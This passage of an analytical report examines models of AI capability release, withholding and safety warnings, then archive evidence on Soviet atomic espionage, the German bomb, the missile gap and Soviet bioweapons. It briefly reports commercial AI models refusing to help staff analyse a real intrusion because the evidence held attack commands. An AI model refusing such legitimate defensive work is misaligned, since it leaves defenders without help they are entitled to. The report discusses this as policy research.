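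Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of weapons technology. Other states objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Several of them were capable of building a bomb within a decade, according to a 1958 American intelligence estimate. The superpowers then added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

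This is suggestive, but the treaty is an imperfect example. The nuclear powers already had the decisive technology, and alliances and security guarantees also discouraged proliferation. Stafford and Trager acknowledge one historian's argument that the United States never considered itself bound to assist states that gave up the bomb, and that it helped some that stayed outside the treaty. Civilian nuclear assistance may also have made weapons easier to build, an effect that statistical studies have tried to measure.

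The leader also needs something useful to share that isn't dangerous. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe how the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links in the early 1960s. These devices prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon, and early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Sharing AI safety methods is harder because some, such as training on human feedback, also make models more capable.

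### Whom withholding delays

Developers usually withhold a dangerous technology to slow attackers while defenders prepare. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that withholding it may slow the defenders more. A state agency or a large criminal group without access to an AI model can steal it, distil it, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign model. A small organisation trying to protect its systems often has none of these options.

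In the model, each group finds an adequate substitute at a rate λ, so the probability that it has one by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After a year of restriction, an attacker has a 61% chance of having a substitute and a defender has a 50% chance. Immediate release would have raised both to 100%, a larger increase for the defender.

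That alone doesn't justify release. Amateur attackers have almost no substitutes, so release gives them nearly the whole capability at once, and nobody can recall the copies. If defenders find substitutes faster than sophisticated attackers, or if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence, restriction can be better even without counting the amateurs.

Restrictions can obstruct defenders, as they did in July 2026 after an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company's staff asked commercial models to analyse the attack, but the models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, a model they could run on their own machines. Commey notes that a single case can't show how often this happens.

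Commey compares four policies, two of which publish the model's weights immediately. The welfare scores below are in arbitrary units, and higher is better. The last column gives the share of 2,048 combinations of assumptions in which each policy came first.

| Policy | Conditions that favour it | Baseline welfare | Came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Severe amateur misuse, slow substitution by attackers | −1.459 | 18% |
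| Defenders first, then public release | High amateur misuse, valuable broad defence | −1.067 | 31% |
| Open weights with safeguards | Moderate amateur misuse | −1.112 | 44% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | Very little amateur misuse | −1.955 | 7% |

Sophisticated attackers can remove the safeguards on open weights, but the safeguards still deter some amateurs. The last column depends heavily on which assumptions Commey allowed. Controlled access came first in 8% of cases with a narrower range of assumptions and in 32% with a wider one. These percentages are not probabilities that a policy is best.

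Giving defenders early access helps only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ, attackers find substitutes at rate λ, and the window lasts for time τ, the chance of success is

μ/(μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In Commey's baseline, defenders need about five months on average to deploy, and a one-year head start succeeds 70% of the time. If defenders need two years and attackers need three months, it succeeds 11% of the time. Even an endless head start would leave that rate at about 11%, so a longer one can't make up for slow defenders.

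Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, are more optimistic about early access. In their model, giving attackers and defenders the same better AI increases attacks without much improving the defenders' position. Giving it to defenders first works better than either releasing it publicly or withholding it from everyone. For one recent AI model, they calculate an optimal head start of about 168 days. But they assume that attackers stay a generation behind throughout, whereas at Commey's baseline rate an attacker would have a 35% chance of finding a substitute in that time. Landolt and colleagues also took their capability estimates from a panel of AI-simulated experts, so the exact figure of 168 days deserves little weight.

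### What a warning reveals

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders fix the vulnerabilities. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, uses this case to introduce a signalling hazard, in which rivals can infer from a true warning about a dangerous capability that the developer has probably made progress. Public records don't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

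In Ding's numerical example, applied to 1,000 imaginary laboratories, 200 find evidence of a dangerous capability and 800 find nothing. Of the 200 with a finding, 140 are advanced, as are 80 of the other 800. A rival that knows only these figures would put the chance that a given laboratory is advanced at 22% (220 in 1,000). If every laboratory with a finding had to publish it, a warning from a laboratory would raise the rival's estimate for that laboratory to 70% (140 in 200).

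When warnings are voluntary, advanced laboratories stay silent more often than others because they lose more if a rival speeds up. At one setting of the model, about 25 of the 140 advanced laboratories publish a warning, compared with about 17 of the other 60. A laboratory that publishes a warning therefore has about a 60% chance of being advanced.

The confirmed danger gives the rival a reason for caution, because an accident would harm it too. The rival gains by accelerating only if the chance that the laboratory is advanced is above 60%. At exactly 60% it is indifferent, and it accelerates after about 61% of warnings. If it always accelerated, more of the advanced laboratories would stay silent and the chance would fall to 44%, too low for the rival to gain by accelerating. If it never accelerated, advanced laboratories would publish as often as the others, and the chance would rise to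 70%.

Warnings still reduce risk in this example. Each one lets defenders lower the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, while acceleration raises it by 4. Since the rival accelerates 61% of the time, each warning lowers the chance by about 0.6 points on average. More generally, if a laboratory's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings lower the expected risk, because the laboratory would keep quiet if they didn't.

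Rewards for warnings can remove this protection. A subsidy or good publicity may persuade a laboratory to issue a warning even when the rival's response does more harm than the warning prevents. In Ding's example, if the reward is large enough, the rival accelerates every time and each warning adds 1 point to the risk. A modest reward can still help by prompting warnings that laboratories would otherwise withhold.

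A confidential channel to defenders works much better. When Ding adds one alongside public warnings, the rival accelerates after only 8% of the public warnings, and the total reduction in risk is more than six times as large, even though the confidential channel reaches fewer defenders. All these results assume that the rival can still catch up. If the lead were insurmountable, news of it would discourage the rival instead.

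### Where the models disagree

The clearest disagreement is about what a developer should do when many others could release the same technology. Bostrom and colleagues see each additional actor as a reason for everyone to be more cautious, but for Commey, additional sources help attackers find substitutes sooner, so caution achieves less. Which view is right depends on whether the others hold back. If they all do, one developer's restraint can keep the technology out of circulation, but if any of them will release it anyway, restraint mainly delays people who can't get it elsewhere.

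Stafford and Trager disagree with Ding about letting a laggard see the leader's progress. In Stafford and Trager's knowledge-sharing deal, seeing each discovery lets the laggard check that the leader is keeping its promise. In Ding's model, the laggard has made no promise and has no shared technology to lose, so the same information may encourage it to race. This suggests public warnings would be less dangerous between rivals that already have a deal.

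| Model | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Bostrom and colleagues | How many actors could release the technology alone, and how often each would misjudge it |
| Stafford and Trager | The gap between leader and laggard, in discoveries |
| Commey | How long attackers and defenders take to find substitutes, and how long defenders take to deploy protection |
| Ding | How often dangerous findings come from advanced projects, and how often rivals accelerate after a warning |

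Analysts can count the developers near the frontier and estimate the gap from release dates. Commey warns that the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one does not show how long any particular attacker has to wait. Ding's model is harder to test, because researchers would need confidential records of laboratories' unpublished findings and the rival's research schedule from before the warning.

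## Archive evidence: Soviet espionage and the atomic bomb, 1941–1950

Intelligence services and weapons laboratories seldom open their files, but many records of the race to build the atomic bomb are now public. Historians can read what Soviet officers reported to Moscow about the Manhattan Project and what Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet programme, thought of those reports. They can therefore investigate how far theft narrowed the American lead, which is only an assumption in the models.

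### The files and their faults

The Venona decrypts are probably the most reliable of these records. They are telegrams between Moscow and Soviet intelligence officers in the United States that American codebreakers deciphered. The officers wrote them as events happened and didn't expect outsiders to read them. But the codebreakers recovered only some of the traffic, the agents appear under cover names, and an officer might exaggerate a source's importance to impress Moscow. In 1949 investigators identified the agent "Charles", also called "Rest", as the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs by comparing the telegrams with his background and movements.

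Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, made long notes from the agency's files. His notebooks fill many of Venona's gaps, but other historians can't see most of the originals, so they can't tell what he left out or copied wrongly.

The KGB also released about 300 pages on atomic espionage, including Kurchatov's comments on the stolen material, to a Russian history institute. The historian David Holloway, listing his sources in the Cold War International History Project's *CWIHP Bulletin 4* (1994), calls these the most important documents declassified by then. The institute tried to publish most of them in 1992, but the Russian atomic ministry had the journal issue withdrawn because publishing two of the documents might have breached the Non-Proliferation Treaty. One of the two described the American plutonium bomb in detail.

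The KGB chose what to release, and around the same time some of its veterans were claiming much of the credit for the Soviet bomb. Khariton and Smirnov reject their claims in *The Khariton version*, but Yulii Khariton had led the bomb's design and had his own reputation to defend. Soviet memoirs have other faults. A 1988 collection about Kurchatov never mentions Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who ran the project. Kurchatov's deputy wrote admiringly of Kurchatov's scientific intuition, but some of the ideas he attributed to it turned out to have come from spies.

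Confessions are better evidence of what spies did than of why they did it. Fuchs confessed in January 1950 after a British interrogator led him to think he might keep his job. He said his conscience had turned him against Soviet communism. After his release from prison, he told KGB officers in Moscow that bourgeois ideas had misled him for a time. Theodore Hall, the youngest physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, said late in life that he had at first meant only to tell the Soviet Union that the bomb project existed. But according to Vassiliev's notes, in 1944 he wanted the Soviet Union to "stay abreast of the progress of experiments and construction".

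The list of spies is also incomplete. Few people outside Soviet military intelligence knew about George Koval until Vladimir Putin honoured him in 2007, as Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval* recounts. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports the discovery of Oscar Seborer, who had worked at Los Alamos. One of the sources who supplied data on plutonium is still unidentified. Any estimate of what the spies contributed could therefore be too low.

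### What the spies took

The first important theft took place before the Manhattan Project began. In the summer of 1941 a British committee reported that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb. John Cairncross, a British official spying for the Soviets, passed on the report, which reached Moscow in October. For a year the Soviet government did nothing with it. German troops were approaching Moscow, and Beria suspected that the British had planted the report. When Kurchatov read it in late 1942, he concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought.

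| Spy | Place of work | What he passed on | When he was exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Los Alamos, then the British laboratory at Harwell | Design of the plutonium bomb, methods of separating uranium, early ideas for a hydrogen bomb | 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | Los Alamos | The principle of the plutonium bomb, methods of separating uranium | 1995 |
| David Greenglass | Los Alamos | A piece of the plutonium bomb's trigger | 1950 |
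| George Koval | Secret American nuclear plants | Uncertain | 2007 |
| Alan Nunn May | The Canadian branch of the project | 162 micrograms of uranium-235, data on a reactor | 1946 |

Vassiliev and the American historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr estimate that Soviet agents obtained about 10,000 pages of technical material. In a 2010 talk at the Carnegie Council, Michael Gordin, a historian of science who wrote *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), put the amount of "very pertinent" information at only about 1,000 pages. Both figures may be right, since agents took whatever they could reach, and much of it was outdated or of little use.

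Historians disagree about how detailed the best stolen material was. Gordin said that Fuchs and Hall supplied the basic idea of the plutonium bomb without dimensions or formulas, and that Soviet scientists had to work out the rest. But a Carnegie Corporation account of Holloway's research (1995) mentions a sketch of the bomb with its components and important dimensions. The withdrawal of the journal issue also suggests that Fuchs sent more than the basic idea. Gordin's description fits the factories better, because the stolen papers did not show how large the factories had to be.

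### How a stolen design got round the uranium monopoly

The simplest atomic bomb, the gun-type bomb, fires one piece of uranium-235 into another to form a critical mass, enough to sustain a chain reaction. But more than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, and a gun-type bomb needs metal that is well over 80% uranium-235. Separating the two isotopes takes enormous plants, especially if the ore is poor.

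Plutonium is easier to obtain, because a reactor makes it from uranium-238. However, plutonium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. In a gun-type bomb, this would set off the reaction before the two pieces had fully come together, and the bomb would fizzle. Implosion solves this by using explosives around a plutonium core to squeeze it from all sides at once. The critical mass falls with the square of the density, so doubling the density cuts the amount needed to a quarter. The difficult part is shaping the explosives so that the pressure arrives evenly.

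Soviet physicists knew that plutonium should work in a bomb, but they had no samples to test and did not know about its spontaneous fission. Fuchs and Hall both told them that a plutonium gun would fail and that implosion would work.

This information was especially valuable because the United States was trying to keep uranium from the Soviet Union. General Groves had secretly bought up what Gordin puts at 97% of the world's known deposits. At the end of the war, American troops removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany due to pass to Soviet control. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get enough uranium. The low-grade ore it had was good enough to make plutonium, but would have made separating uranium-235 slower and more expensive. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway says that the Soviet Union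 had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. If it had obtained some sooner, its first bomb would have been a gun-type weapon.

The stolen design therefore undermined the control of materials by making the available ore more useful. But even without espionage, the monopoly was weaker than Groves thought. Hardly anyone had looked for uranium before 1939, so 97% of the known deposits was a much smaller share of all the uranium in the ground. In 1946 Soviet prospectors found large deposits in the mountains of eastern Germany, and by 1951 about 200,000 people were mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

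Having two sources for implosion mattered because Soviet officials feared a trap. An American agency that had discovered one spy could have fed him a false design, and the project's leaders had reason to think that Beria would have them shot if the test failed. If they saw a one-in-five chance that any given source was passing on false information, and the sources were independent, the chance that both were doing so would be one in 25. A plot would also have required both physicists to pass on the same false information. The sources could still have agreed because Los Alamos had made an honest mistake, but the explosion over Nagasaki ruled that out by showing that the design worked.

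### Why American security failed

The Manhattan Project kept its existence secret from most of Congress and from the enemy, but failed to keep its work from the Soviet Union, then an ally. The historian Alex Wellerstein argues that secrecy at home was one of the project's main aims and may have drawn effort away from catching Soviet spies. Groves worried that Congress would discover the project's huge cost and cut its funding, or investigate him after the war. He later told Congress that his security staff had concentrated more on leaks and careless talk than on disloyalty. The FBI and army intelligence, which disliked each other, split responsibility for finding spies.

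Groves's main protection was compartmentalisation, which meant giving workers only the information they needed for their own tasks. He had to relax it at Los Alamos, where J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, argued that physicists working on different parts of the bomb had to discuss them with one another. Groves let senior staff do so. Fuchs and Hall therefore worked in the laboratory that had the most valuable secrets and some of the freest discussion.

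The project also couldn't reject everyone with suspect politics without losing scientists it needed. Many of the best physicists of the 1930s sympathised with communism, often because they saw it as the strongest opponent of fascism. Fuchs had fled Germany because the Gestapo was after him as a communist activist. He came to Los Alamos with the British delegation. Hall was a communist who had graduated from Harvard at 18.

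Hall and Fuchs both spied mainly out of conviction. Hall said he wanted to prevent an American monopoly on the bomb. Fuchs accepted some money, but told his courier he took it to prove his loyalty. Relatives helped several spies, including Fuchs, Greenglass and Seborer, which may have made it harder for them to stop.

Haste explains some of these failures. Fear of a German bomb made Groves hire quickly, take people he might otherwise have refused, and let scientists at Los Alamos discuss their work with each other. But haste doesn't explain the rivalry between the agencies, the preoccupation with Congress, or the appeal of communism. Some important leaks happened without a crash programme. Cairncross took the British report while the project was still small, and Fuchs kept spying at Harwell for several years after the war.

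The Soviet project is a useful comparison because it was also large and hurried. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked for it in some way. Yet Gordin says that Western agencies had no human spies inside the Soviet Union during the American nuclear monopoly. A police state that shot suspected traitors could hurry without leaking much, and the West had no ideology that attracted Soviet physicists as communism attracted Fuchs and Hall. Hurry probably made theft easier, but how much easier seems to have depended on whether there were willing spies and how closely the state watched them.

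The Soviet Union needed only a few spies to get the design of the bomb. Even fifty spies would have been one in ten thousand of the Manhattan Project's workers. Vetting that caught 90% of those spies would have left five, and if Fuchs had been one of the five, Moscow would still have had the design.

### What the United States published

Soviet scientists got much of what they needed without spies. The Smyth Report, the official public account of the Manhattan Project, described which methods had worked and how large the plants had to be.

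Groves wanted the Smyth Report to set limits on what former employees could say, because he feared that unplanned disclosures could start "a scientific battle which would end up in congress". Many scientists also thought that citizens of a democracy should understand a weapon their government had used. Its authors expected the Soviet Union to learn most of the contents easily anyway.

The censors' rule was to leave out anything that a well-equipped laboratory could not work out within one or two years. They therefore left out implosion but included the general methods of producing uranium-235 and plutonium. Szilard objected that the report showed "the road along which any other nations will have to travel". Under the censors' rule, each published item could save a rival as much as one or two years. The total saving would be less than the sum of these, since a laboratory can work on several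 problems at once, but many historians credit spying with saving only about one or two years.

Beria and Kurchatov showed the stolen documents only to the heads of large laboratories and their deputies, who had to sign a promise not to share them. But the Soviet government translated the Smyth Report and distributed it widely, and it became a textbook for thousands of engineers and plant workers. The writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn read a copy in a labour camp and later, in a Moscow prison, gave a talk on it to a scientific society his cellmates had formed.

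Gordin therefore thinks historians have paid too much attention to espionage and too little to open publication. That is plausible for the factories, where both the Soviet Union and the United States spent most of their effort. Nobody has measured how much time the report saved. In a symposium review of Gordin's book, the historian Barton Bernstein writes that the report's effect on the Soviet bomb is still unclear because too much of the Soviet programme remains secret (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011, *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race*).

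### How much time the spies saved

In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union two to three years, and that without it the first test would have come in 1951 or 1952. This seems to be his informed judgement as a historian, and he doesn't derive it from a model. In the 2018 interview he says only that Soviet physicists would have gone "more slowly" without intelligence.

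Gordin doubts that the thefts saved any time. The stolen papers were in English, incomplete and often old, and they came from people Beria did not trust. Beria had separate laboratories check the same results repeatedly. Khariton's team also had to verify Fuchs's description of the bomb, according to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books. Most Soviet scientists never saw the papers, and some worked on problems their superiors already had answers to. Gordin concedes, though, that the theft "surely saved much uncertainty".

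Checking an answer is usually faster than finding it, which supports Holloway's view. A team that knows a plutonium gun will fail doesn't waste months designing one. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American bomb because they were under pressure to finish quickly. They knew the alternatives better than anyone, so their choice is good evidence that copying was quicker, or at least safer.

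The schedule partly supports Gordin. Kurchatov first aimed to finish in 1947. The project then had trouble making plutonium and enriching uranium, and had to shut down its first production reactor for repairs. A finished design can't be tested until there is enough plutonium, so a design shortcut saves time only if the design would otherwise have been the last part ready.

The first Soviet experimental reactor started in December 1946. As a rough calculation, suppose that, without spies, Soviet physicists had discovered the problem with the plutonium gun early in 1947, soon after they could make plutonium samples. They would then have had about two and a half years to develop implosion before the actual test date. Los Alamos abandoned its own plutonium gun in July 1944 and tested an implosion bomb a year later. Even if the Soviet team had taken twice as long, the bomb would still have been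 ready by the actual test date. The test would have slipped to 1951 or 1952 only if the design had taken at least four and a half years.

Even if Soviet scientists had never solved implosion, they could have built a gun bomb some time after their first enriched uranium arrived in 1951. The stolen bomb design alone could therefore have saved them at most about two or three years. But spies also sent information on reactors and uranium separation, and if this sped up production, espionage could have saved more time overall.

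Reducing uncertainty also saves time on average. In August 1949 the Soviet Union had enough plutonium for only one bomb. If its own design would have had a one-in-three chance of failing, and a failure would have caused a year's delay, then using a proven design saved about four months on average. Gordin's concession about uncertainty therefore makes it hard to argue that the theft saved no time.

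The hydrogen bomb provides a partial test, because spies helped much less with it. In 1948 Fuchs gave Moscow an early American concept that turned out not to work. One Soviet group received it, but another, which included Andrei Sakharov, did not. Sakharov came up with a different design, which the Soviet Union tested in 1953. Holloway found no evidence that stolen plans contributed to that design or to the more powerful type tested in 1955. Even counting from 1955, the Soviet Union trailed the United States by slightly less time than it had with the atomic bomb. This confirms that Soviet physicists could manage alone, and that stolen information can mislead. However, by the 1950s they also had trained staff and working plants, so the comparison can't show how long they would have taken to build an atomic bomb alone in the 1940s.

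Neither historian can observe how long the Soviet programme would have taken without spies. It would still have had the Smyth Report, the example of Hiroshima, and the uranium that Soviet troops captured in Germany. Gordin writes in the 2011 symposium that he avoids speculating about what might have happened, but in his 2010 talk he said that Soviet scientists would probably have built the bomb "in not much longer" without stolen information. Any estimate of the time saved requires a guess of this kind. On this evidence, a saving of several months to about two years seems most likely, and three years is possible if the spies also speeded up work on the plants.

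### Trust, the hydrogen bomb and Korea

The theft affected relations between the two governments even before the Americans discovered it. In July 1945, at the Potsdam Conference, Truman told Stalin that the United States had an unusually destructive new weapon, without saying that it was atomic. Truman thought Stalin had not understood. But Stalin already knew about the Manhattan Project from his spies, so the remark showed him how little Truman intended to share. Holloway thinks a franker statement might have reduced the distrust a little, though Stalin would still have wanted a bomb.

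The spies began to be exposed in September 1945, when Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with documents that implicated Nunn May. In The Daily Beast's *The Spy Who Started the Cold War*, the historian Amy Knight says the case led many people to connect domestic communism with Soviet espionage. The case became public early in 1946, while American officials were working on a plan to put atomic energy under international control, and this may have made sharing atomic information harder to defend in Washington.

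Espionage probably didn't decide the plan's fate. Bernstein points out that the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors early and trust the United States to share its secrets later. If the Americans had broken off halfway, they would have kept their monopoly and learned a great deal about Soviet industry. Stalin suspected that this was the plan's purpose. He would probably have refused it even if no spy had ever been caught, so espionage could at most have spoiled a small chance of agreement.

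The effect on the hydrogen bomb is easier to trace. On 31 January 1950, four days after Fuchs's written confession, Truman ordered work on the bomb to continue. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) leaves open whether the confession affected that order, but says that the Fuchs case definitely influenced Truman's secret order in March to speed up the programme. Soviet physicists had recommended a hydrogen bomb programme in the summer of 1949, but Beria had not acted. He responded to Truman's January announcement by preparing decrees within weeks, and Stalin signed them at once.

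This resembles the pattern in the race models, where enmity and a narrower gap both make racers less cautious. But the spies were only one cause. The Soviet test had already started a fierce debate in Washington, and Gordin stresses that supporters of the hydrogen bomb used the test to argue for a weapon they had long wanted. The news about Fuchs probably strengthened their case, and a few days later Senator Joseph McCarthy began his public campaign against communists in the government.

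The most serious possible consequence was the Korean War. Stalin had refused to support an earlier North Korean plan to invade the South, but agreed in 1950. Gordin told the Carnegie Council that much evidence pointed to the Soviet bomb as a major motive for the attack, though the North Korean archives are closed. Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev also argue that Stalin expected the bomb to deter American intervention. If so, he was wrong, because American troops were fighting in Korea within days of the invasion.

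By then, Communists had also won the civil war in China, most American troops had left South Korea, and the Soviet Union had signed an alliance with China. Any of these changes could have made an invasion look less risky. Stalin had no usable bomb immediately after the 1949 test. He had also said publicly that atomic weapons frightened only people with weak nerves, though he may have been bluffing. The bomb could have contributed to his decision to approve the invasion, but the evidence doesn't show that he would have refused without it.

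Espionage could have helped cause the Korean War only if it also brought the Soviet bomb forward by more than about five months, the time between the first Soviet test and Stalin's signal that he approved the invasion. If it saved less time than that, Stalin would have had a bomb by then anyway. If it saved a year or two, then without the spies he would have had to decide before his first test.

Hall believed that an American monopoly was itself dangerous, and Sakharov later wrote that the world was safer with more than one nuclear power. The Korean War offers some support for this view. Truman and Eisenhower both considered using atomic bombs there, and fear of Soviet escalation was one of several reasons against it. The Soviet bomb may have encouraged Stalin to approve the war, but it may also have helped keep the war from becoming nuclear.

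## Archive evidence: what governments believed about their rivals' progress

Soviet agents stole designs and told Moscow who else was trying to build an atomic bomb. By early 1942 they had correctly reported that the United States, Britain and Germany all had programmes. Later that year the Soviet Union expanded its own, during the German invasion. In three other cases from the same century, a government believed that a rival was building a weapon that the rival had abandoned or barely begun.

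### The German bomb

Scientists in Britain and the United States pressed for an atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would get one first. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, warned in a secret memorandum that no shelter would protect people against such a weapon. They thought the best defence was to be able to retaliate with one, so they wanted production to start even if Britain never meant to attack with it. Frisch later explained that the idea was fairly obvious and that some German scientists had very probably had it too. He had no information from inside Germany, so he was inferring this from what he knew himself.

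It was sensible to infer that Germany might be ahead in the race for a bomb. Ord points out that the German government committed to nuclear research earlier than the American government did, and spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. German physicists had worked out by July 1940 that plutonium could fuel a bomb. In April 1942 their experimental reactor began to produce more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before an American reactor did.

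But Germany was not racing. In the first half of 1942 its leaders decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb. Half of the German nuclear physicists whose work had been cited before 1933 had emigrated. Those who stayed had mismeasured how well graphite slows neutrons, so they depended on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies kept sabotaging. They did not try the most efficient arrangement of uranium until February 1945, and they never achieved a self-sustaining reaction.

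The Allies did surprisingly little to find out how far Germany had got towards a bomb. Ord finds this especially puzzling because they worked so hard to sabotage the Norwegian heavy-water plant. British analysts had concluded by early 1944 that Germany had no large programme, but General Groves wanted proof. He sent the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, to follow the Allied armies through Italy and later France and Germany. In November 1944 its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, learned from captured papers in Strasbourg that the Germans did not even have a working reactor. The following April the mission dismantled Germany's last experimental reactor, in a cave at Haigerloch.

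Joseph Rotblat had shared his idea for a bomb because he feared Germany. He left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, when he learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project, and he seems to have been the only scientist who left for that reason. In 1985 he recalled that most of those who stayed had said they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few worried about their careers.

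The government had its own reasons to continue. It wanted to defeat Japan, preferably before the Soviet Union could claim a share of the victory, and it had already spent a great deal. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. By Ord's figures, 1944 alone accounted for 51% of the programme's spending, so the government had spent most of the money by the time the good news arrived from Strasbourg.

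Earlier news might have made more difference. When Groves took over in September 1942, the United States had spent about $15 million, less than 1% of the eventual total. Germany had made its decision a few months before, so a well-placed spy in Berlin could have reported it in time. Even then, Groves might have gone ahead in case Germany changed its mind.

Einstein, who had signed the letter urging Roosevelt to act, said after the war that he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Ord thinks it was reasonable to race, given what the Allies could know and what a German monopoly would have meant. He also notes that the race made a German bomb a little more likely, as the Allies could have foreseen, because German officials saw signs of the American work and sped up their own slightly. The race also produced the designs that Fuchs and Hall gave to Moscow.

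### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik with the same kind of rocket. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1959 he said that one plant had made 250 in a year. His son Sergei, a rocket engineer, later recalled asking him how he could say such things when the country had only two or three. Khrushchev replied that the important thing was that the Americans believed it.

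In December 1957, American intelligence agencies jointly estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the early 1960s. They had little evidence of actual missiles, so they based the estimate mainly on what Soviet industry could make. The agencies also disagreed in ways that suited their budgets. In June 1961, the majority thought the Soviets had between 50 and 100 launchers. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles itself, thought they had at least 120. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, thought they had only a few.

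The Army and Navy were right. The Soviet Union had about four operational launchers, all at Plesetsk in the north. Its first ICBM was enormous, took many hours to prepare and needed a huge launch site, so the government built hardly any and waited for a better model.

American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union by May 1960, when the Soviets shot one down and the flights stopped. That August, the first successful Corona satellite photographed more Soviet territory in one mission than the planes had in four years. After several more missions, the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25 in September 1961. Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for Britain and the United States, also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. Because the photographs and Penkovsky's reports were independent, each made the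 other more convincing.

By then the false estimate had already had an effect. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and within weeks of taking office he sped up production of the Minuteman and Polaris missiles. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 656 Polaris missiles in submarines. It built most of these after learning the estimate was wrong, so the estimate can't explain the whole build-up. The Air Force had asked for far more, and Congress wanted a large force. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country would have built fewer missiles if it had known more about Soviet plans. Satellites showed how many launchers the Soviet Union had, but not how many more it planned to build.

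In October 1961 a senior American official announced publicly that the United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union. This reassured Americans, but Khrushchev, who had always known he was behind, could no longer bluff. A year later he put missiles in Cuba, which many historians see as partly an attempt to close the gap cheaply. By the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union had more than 1,000 ICBMs.

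### The Soviet biological programme

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities, as the arms control scholar Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. At about the same time, the Soviet government, which had worked on biological weapons since 1928, set up a much larger programme to improve them by genetic engineering. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its peak and violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed in April 1972.

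Scientists who joined the Soviet biological weapons programme had to attend KGB briefings, where officers told them that the United States was still developing such weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, draws on interviews with many of these scientists, some of whom had found the briefings a crude appeal to patriotism. In August 1972 four Soviet officials toured former American weapons buildings that were about to become cancer laboratories, and their leader complained that the visit was superficial. The Soviets suspected that the Americans had closed the military laboratories but moved the work to universities and companies. Wellerstein (2012), in *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, explains this suspicion by saying that Soviet officials expected the Americans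 to cheat because they would have done so themselves.

Soviet biological weapons inspectors did not get a proper look at the American sites until December 1991. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (History News Network, 2010) reports that a Soviet scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed the Soviet programme, and that the Kremlin then debated how to keep covering it up. Western protests led to an exchange of visits. Ken Alibek was first deputy chief of Biopreparat, the agency at the centre of the Soviet programme, which had more than forty sites. He writes in *Biohazard* that he toured the American facilities and found no weapons programme, but that his superiors wanted him to report that he had found one. Wellerstein relays a warning from Leitenberg that some of Alibek's stories are right and some are not.

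American intelligence had encouraged the false belief. The best-known deception is Operation Shocker. In 1959 the FBI arranged for an Army sergeant, Joseph Cassidy, to meet a Soviet naval attaché, who recruited him. Lobster's *Cold War Stories* describes how he then fed the Soviets false information about American chemical weapons, partly so that their chemists would pursue research that led nowhere. The operation ran for 23 years and drew in ten Soviet spies, according to David Wise's book *Cassidy's Run* (Penguin Random House, 2000). But it mainly concerned nerve gas, and American intelligence seems to have passed the biological story to the Soviets largely through other channels.

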